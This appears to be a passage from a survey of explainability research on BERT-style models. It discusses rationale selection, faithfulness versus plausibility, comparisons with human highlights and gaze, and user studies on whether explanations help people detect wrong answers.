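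These problems have continued with BERT. In *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*, Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that word selectors built on BERT matched human-marked evidence less closely than those built on small recurrent networks. On beer reviews, the F1 for this overlap was 32.0 with BERT and 44.9 with a three-layer recurrent network. In 12.4% of the test reviews, the BERT version predicted correctly although it selected at most 20% of the human-marked words and at least half of its selection was punctuation or function words. They attribute this to the upper layers, where the vectors of different words become so similar that a selector can hardly distinguish them. They got better selections by using the lower layers to select and the upper layers to predict. This may be less of a problem when selecting whole sentences, but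 they tested only words.

Training can go wrong even without a code that looks deliberate. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* that the selector determines which text the answering part sees. If it happens to pick a meaningless phrase more often for one label, the answering part will learn to associate the phrase with that label, even though the full dataset contains no such link. Their method searches for these associations and trains the answering part not to use them.

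### Agreement and validity

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, an August 2026 paper from the company Guide Labs, sets out general requirements for models with built-in explanations. It defines an explanation as faithful if it meets two conditions, agreement and validity. Agreement means that the explanation's scores predict the effect of intervening on the model, within a stated tolerance. Validity means that the intervention produces inputs or internal states of a kind the model was trained to handle.

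In the running example, a high score for "important" would meet the first condition if it correctly predicted the fall in the start score when a mask token replaced the word. It would still fail the second, because fine-tuning on SQuAD never included mask tokens.

Selector models do well on validity when they block sentences, because the answering part was trained on selected text. Agreement depends on whether the selector runs again after someone edits a blocked sentence. The prediction of "no change" is exactly right if the selection is held fixed, but it can fail if the selector runs again, as in the okapi example.

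Guide Labs built a generative model, Steerling-8B, to meet both conditions. It was trained on masked text, so inputs with masked words resemble its training data. Before the output, it also splits its internal state into contributions from labelled concepts and a remainder. A word's output score is the sum of these parts. If a score of 5.0 consists of 2.0 from "wildlife", 1.2 from "place names" and 1.8 from the remainder, removing the "wildlife" contribution must lower it to 3.0.

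The arithmetic doesn't guarantee that the labels are right. A concept labelled "sports" might also carry information about gender, and the scores would still correctly predict the effect of removing the concept. The paper calls this concept leakage, and it also requires that the labels describe what the concepts encode and that the concepts account for enough of the prediction. Leakage resembles the comma code because in both cases the explanation identifies the right part of the model but misleads people about the information in it.

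Steerling-8B's average benchmark performance is within about 10% of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Its concept scores required labelled concepts throughout pretraining, so they are not available for an existing BERT model. The masking is easier to transfer because, according to the paper, adding masked text during fine-tuning can make word-removal scores valid. This is essentially the counterfactual training that Hase and colleagues tested on BERT.

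## Comparisons with human readers and tests with users

Some researchers judge explanations by measuring how many of the highlighted words people would also mark as evidence, and others compare attention weights with readers' eye movements. Both comparisons measure plausibility, or how reasonable an explanation looks to people. A plausible explanation may or may not be faithful to how the model reached its answer. User studies test whether an explanation helps someone tell a right answer from a wrong one.

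### Overlap with the words people mark

Ramnath, Nema and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Rationale Extraction for Deep QA models*, used Integrated Gradients to extract a rationale for each answer from BERT and three older models, BiDAF, DCN and QANet. As in their layer study, they ranked the passage words using a zero baseline, 50 steps and the Euclidean norm. They then replaced one word after another with zeros, starting with the top-ranked, until the model gave a wrong answer. The words replaced by that point are the rationale.

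For comparison, they picked 500 SQuAD questions and had annotators mark the passage words most important for reaching the answer, with instructions not to mark only the answer. Annotators worked in pairs, and the researchers dropped questions on which a pair could not agree.

Precision is the share of the extracted words that people also marked. Recall is the share of the words people marked that the method also extracted. One question is "What was Maria Curie the first female recipient of?", and its answer is "Nobel Prize". People marked seven words, not counting the stopword "of", which the comparison ignores: "Maria", "Curie", "first", "female", "recipient", "Nobel" and "Prize".

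| Model | Extracted words | Precision | Recall | Recall without the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Nobel, Prize | 2/2 = 100% | 2/7 = 29% | 0/5 = 0% |
| QANet | Maria, Curie, female, Nobel, Prize | 5/5 = 100% | 5/7 = 71% | 3/5 = 60% |

BERT's rationale has perfect precision but only repeats the answer. The next table gives the percentages for the whole sample. Its last column is recall divided by precision, with the answer included in both.

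| Model | Precision / recall, with the answer | Precision / recall, without the answer | Recall ÷ precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 94.9 / 17.5 | 22.8 / 5.1 | 0.18 |
| BiDAF | 85.8 / 19.8 | 29.4 / 8.7 | 0.23 |
| QANet | 83.1 / 19.6 | 28.3 / 8.2 | 0.24 |
| DCN | 65.1 / 26.9 | 22.7 / 14.4 | 0.41 |

The paper's abstract gives different ranges, about 40% to 80% for precision and 6% to 19% for recall. According to the text, precision also drops by 10% to 20% without the answer, but the table shows drops of 42 to 72 points. Perhaps the abstract and text describe an earlier set of results. In both versions, recall is far lower than precision.

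### Why short rationales have low recall

If people mark ten words and a method extracts two, recall cannot exceed 20%, even if both words are among the ten. Precision is the number of shared words divided by the length of the extracted rationale, and recall is the same number divided by the length of the human one. Recall divided by precision therefore gives the length of the extracted rationale relative to the human one. With averages over many questions this is only an estimate, but it suggests that BERT's rationales are about a fifth as long as people's and DCN's about two fifths as long.

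Length also seems to explain why DCN has the highest recall. For words outside the answer, BERT and DCN have almost the same precision, so DCN's words are no better chosen than BERT's, but there are more of them. On average, the program had to remove 21.5% of the passage before DCN's answer became wrong, compared with 7.2% for BERT. Ramnath and colleagues suggest instead that DCN's attributions are more complete because DCN matches the question with the passage in a simpler way.

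The stopping rule keeps the rationales short, because the search often ends as soon as it removes a word of the answer. But the annotators were instructed to mark more than the answer. Low recall is therefore weak evidence that BERT used little besides the answer. A fairer comparison would leave the answer in place and extract as many other words as people marked.

Pafla, Larson and Hancock avoided the stopping rule in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) and still found little agreement. They asked 40 people to answer SQuAD questions and explain their answers in writing or by highlighting the passage. People highlighted 14.6 words on average. The researchers then averaged the attribution scores that these words received for a BERT-large model, where 1 would mean full agreement. When the person and the model were both right or both wrong, the average was 0.24 for Integrated Gradients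 and 0.22 for a version of layer-wise relevance propagation adapted to transformers. These averages depend on how each method scales its scores, so they don't translate directly into a share of words.

### Eye movements and attention

Eye tracking records where people look as they read, rather than what they highlight as important when asked. In *Interpreting Attention Models with Human Visual Attention in Machine Reading Comprehension*, Sood, Tannert and colleagues (2020) tracked the eye movements of 23 native English speakers as they read film plots and answered questions about them. The comparison with models covers 32 texts of about 200 to 250 words and five-option multiple-choice questions.

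One study compared each word's share of readers' gaze with its share of attention in the nine best models of each of three kinds: LSTMs (recurrent networks), CNNs (convolutional networks) and XLNet, a transformer that had outperformed BERT on many tasks. For each text, it measured how far the models' attention diverged from the gaze and counted how many of the nine models answered correctly. A negative correlation between divergence and the number of correct answers means that models tended to do better on texts where their attention resembled people's gaze.

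| Models | Accuracy on the validation set | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 84.4% | −0.73 | below 0.001 |
| CNN | 82.6% | −0.72 | below 0.001 |
| XLNet | 91.0% | −0.16 | 0.381 |

In the older networks, attention closer to human gaze was associated with better answers, but the transformer, XLNet, showed no significant relation. XLNet answered more questions correctly than the LSTMs even though its attention was significantly less similar to human gaze, so a model evidently doesn't need human-like attention weights to answer well.

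However, the correlation for XLNet is a weak test. Sood and colleagues chose 16 texts on which most of the LSTMs and CNNs failed and 16 on which most succeeded. The XLNet models were right on nearly all of them, which left little variation for the divergence to correlate with. The cause of the correlation is uncertain even for the older networks. A confusing plot might both change how people read and mislead a network. The easy and difficult texts also had different groups of readers.

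Gaze and attention weights may also measure different things. Readers look longer at rare words and at places where they have to draw an inference, so a long look can indicate difficulty as well as importance. Whether attention weights explain predictions at all is disputed. The researchers did not test BERT, and for XLNet they used only the last of 24 layers and took the largest weight in each token's row.

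### Why agreement with people can mislead

In the Curie example, the seven words people chose are the answer and all the content words that the passage shares with the question. A program could highlight these words with perfect precision and recall without examining any model. If a model answers "Nobel Prize" only because it is the one award in the passage, a faithful explanation might highlight just those two words and have a recall of 29%. Judging the two explanations by their overlap with people's choices would favor the program's explanation over the faithful one.

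Low overlap is just as ambiguous, because the model may reach its answers differently from people, the attribution method may misrepresent the model, or the procedure may stop too early. DeYoung and colleagues therefore treat agreement with human rationales as a measure of plausibility only. *QUACKIE* (2020) argues that any standard based on human annotation favours plausibility by construction. It instead builds a classification task from question answering data, so that the correct explanations follow from the task itself. This removes the annotators' preferences but still doesn't show which text a particular model used.

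Pafla and colleagues noticed that they considered an explanation good when the machine's highlights matched the words they would have chosen, and were disappointed when the highlights didn't match. They call this explanation confirmation bias.

### Plausibility and faithfulness on BERT and RoBERTa

Faithfulness and plausibility can still go together in practice. Lu and Ma (2024), in *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?*, compared six explanation methods on BERT-base and RoBERTa-base. The tasks were all text classification: the sentiment of film reviews, the intent behind short commands, and the topics of newsgroup posts. GPT-4 stood in for human experts, ranking the words by importance given only the text and the label. On samples from the first two tasks, its rankings correlated with one researcher's at 0.71 to 0.86.

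The table shows comprehensiveness on the newsgroup posts, and higher values are better. Shapley values average a word's effect over different combinations of the other words.

| Source of the ranking | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| LIME | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Attention weights | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Attention rollout | 0.13 | 0.12 |

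Lu and Ma conclude that faithfulness and plausibility can be complementary. Shapley values and LIME did best on faithfulness, and on the two tasks with short texts they also shared more than 60% of their top four words with GPT-4. But the film review excerpts explained for BERT averaged 7.4 words, and two random choices of four words from a text that short would share more than half on average. The methods' full word rankings correlated only weakly with GPT-4's. The faithfulness test also favours Shapley values and LIME because they alter the text in a similar way to the test.

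GPT-4 had no access to BERT or RoBERTa, yet its guesses scored much better than Integrated Gradients. General knowledge of the task can produce a good score without any information about the particular model. In a film review, for example, "enjoy" suggests a positive verdict to almost any reader, so removing it will probably affect almost any competent classifier. Such guesses fail when a model takes a shortcut, as RoBERTa did when it kept answering "yes" after "documentary" became "romance".

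For large language models, *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) cites a similar result by Fayyaz and colleagues. Attributions were more faithful than the explanations models gave when prompted, and agreed better with human rationales.

A newer test on BERT and RoBERTa is less encouraging. In *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained base and large versions to recognise biased sentences in US news, another text classification task. Experts had marked the words responsible for the bias, and some of the models received extra training to direct their last-layer attention to those words. The researchers measured plausibility by how well attention-based scores ranked the experts' words above the others.

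To measure faithfulness, they looked for small sets of attention heads that carried the relevant information. They masked the experts' words, restored the original activations of selected heads, and measured how much of the original difference between biased and unbiased sentences returned. They found no consistent relation between this measure and plausibility, and recommend evaluating the two separately.

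However, Chen and colleagues measure faithfulness for attention heads, not highlighted words. The signal might be concentrated in a few heads or spread over many, whether or not the highlights are right. They also read the output with a newly trained linear classifier instead of the model's own. The study therefore can't show that plausible highlights are unfaithful. It does show that researchers can train attention to resemble expert judgement, but a better match after such training is not evidence that the model's predictions depend more on the highlighted words.

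### Detecting wrong answers

In *Do Explanations Help Users Detect Errors in Open-Domain QA?*, González, Bansal and colleagues (2021) tested directly whether explanations are useful. An open-domain question answering system first has to find a relevant passage, in this case on Wikipedia. The explanation was either the sentence containing the answer or the whole retrieved passage of about 100 tokens.

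The study had seven conditions with 75 crowdworkers each. Every worker accepted or rejected 40 answers, half of them correct. Accepting a correct answer earned 15 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 15 cents, and rejecting an answer earned nothing. The table shows the percentage of answers that workers judged correctly; accepting everything would give 50. All versions with evidence or a summary also stated the system's confidence.

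| What users received | Spoken | On screen |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 57.2 | – |
| Answer and confidence | 68.1 | – |
| Also a summary written by the researchers | 71.3 | – |
| Also the evidence sentence | 75.6 | 74.7 |
| Also the evidence paragraph | 70.4 | 77.6 |

In the spoken version, adding the evidence sentence raised accuracy by 7.5 points over confidence alone, a significant gain. The paragraph took 30 to 40 seconds to hear, and its gain of 2.3 points was not significant. On screen, the paragraph had the highest score, but its lead over the sentence was not significant. No group saw only the answer and confidence on screen, so the spoken comparison gives a cleaner estimate of how much evidence helps.

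People accepted 40% of the wrong answers with spoken confidence alone, 34% with the spoken sentence, and 30% with the paragraph on screen. Since half of the answers were right, we can infer from the accuracies that acceptance of right answers rose from about 76% to about 85% with either explanation.

Even with evidence, people accepted nearly a third of the wrong answers. In 60% to 65% of the questions that often misled them, the explanation made a wrong answer seem plausible without confirming it. For example, many people accepted the system's answer that Saint Anthony of Padua is the patron saint of adoptive parents, although the evidence described him as a Portuguese priest and friar and did not mention adoption. In most of the other cases, the evidence shared misleading words with the question.

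The real benefit may be smaller, because González and colleagues removed questions where a correct answer came with evidence that did not support it. Users' opinions also did not reliably reflect the benefit. In an earlier version of the paper, *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (2020), at least 80% of participants in every condition with confidence or an explanation found the responses helpful, although accuracy differed by up to 9.5 points between these conditions.

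These results concern the evidence for an answer rather than how the system found it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) makes this distinction for systems that generate answers from retrieved documents. A cited passage may support an answer without having caused it. Users can check the answer against such a passage as well as they can against one that did cause it, so testing whether they detect errors doesn't measure faithfulness. The same limitation applies to Schuff's user study of models that select their evidence.

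### Highlights on a passage that users can already read

The second experiment by Pafla and colleagues is a closer test of the attribution methods used on BERT. Each of 136 new participants judged eight answers to SQuAD questions, and half of the answers were wrong. Everyone could read the passage, and most groups also received an explanation. The machine highlights marked the 15 highest-scoring words.

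| Highlighted words | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| None | 79.2% |
| Integrated Gradients | 80.8% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 72.5% |
| Words chosen by people | 71.9% |
| The answer only | 71.7% |

None of these differences is significant. The researchers acknowledge that, with as few as 15 people per condition, the study could easily have missed a small effect, but there is no sign of a large benefit. Participants rated the human highlights as significantly more helpful than either kind of machine highlight, but were no better at judging the answers when they had them.

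People who trusted the system more also tended to judge fewer answers correctly (a correlation of −0.38). This is partly because half of the answers in the study were wrong, which gave suspicious participants an advantage. Across all conditions, including those with written explanations, participants accepted 95% of the right answers and 48% of the wrong ones.

In González's experiment, the evidence gave users information they didn't have, which González and colleagues suggest as a reason for their positive result. In Pafla's, the highlights only pointed to words in a passage of at most 175 words that was already on the screen. This difference probably matters a good deal. Pafla and colleagues think highlights might be more useful for navigating longer texts.

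### Written explanations and sources

Nobody appears to have repeated González's experiment exactly, but Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked a similar question about generated answers. Each of 308 participants answered eight two-option factual questions, seeing a response to each question before answering it. Half of the responses were right. The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong. Some responses included an explanation written by ChatGPT, some included links to sources, and some included both. The last column is the average accuracy over right and wrong responses.

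| Response | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| With an explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The results for sources support González's finding that evidence helps people reject wrong answers, but people agreed with more wrong answers when the answers came with a written explanation. A retrieved passage exists independently of the answer and may contradict it, whereas ChatGPT wrote these explanations in response to prompts asking why a given answer was correct, even when the answer was wrong.

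Three of the twelve wrong explanations contained contradictions. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, followed by population figures of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contained a contradiction like this.

A written explanation may also discourage people from checking the evidence. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, 2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, found that participants consistently used the underlying evidence to check the system's claims. They consulted it less often when they also had a written explanation, but still turned to it when the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 28% of people clicked on a source under a wrong answer when there was no explanation and 22% when there was one, though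 the effect of explanations on clicking was not statistically significant.
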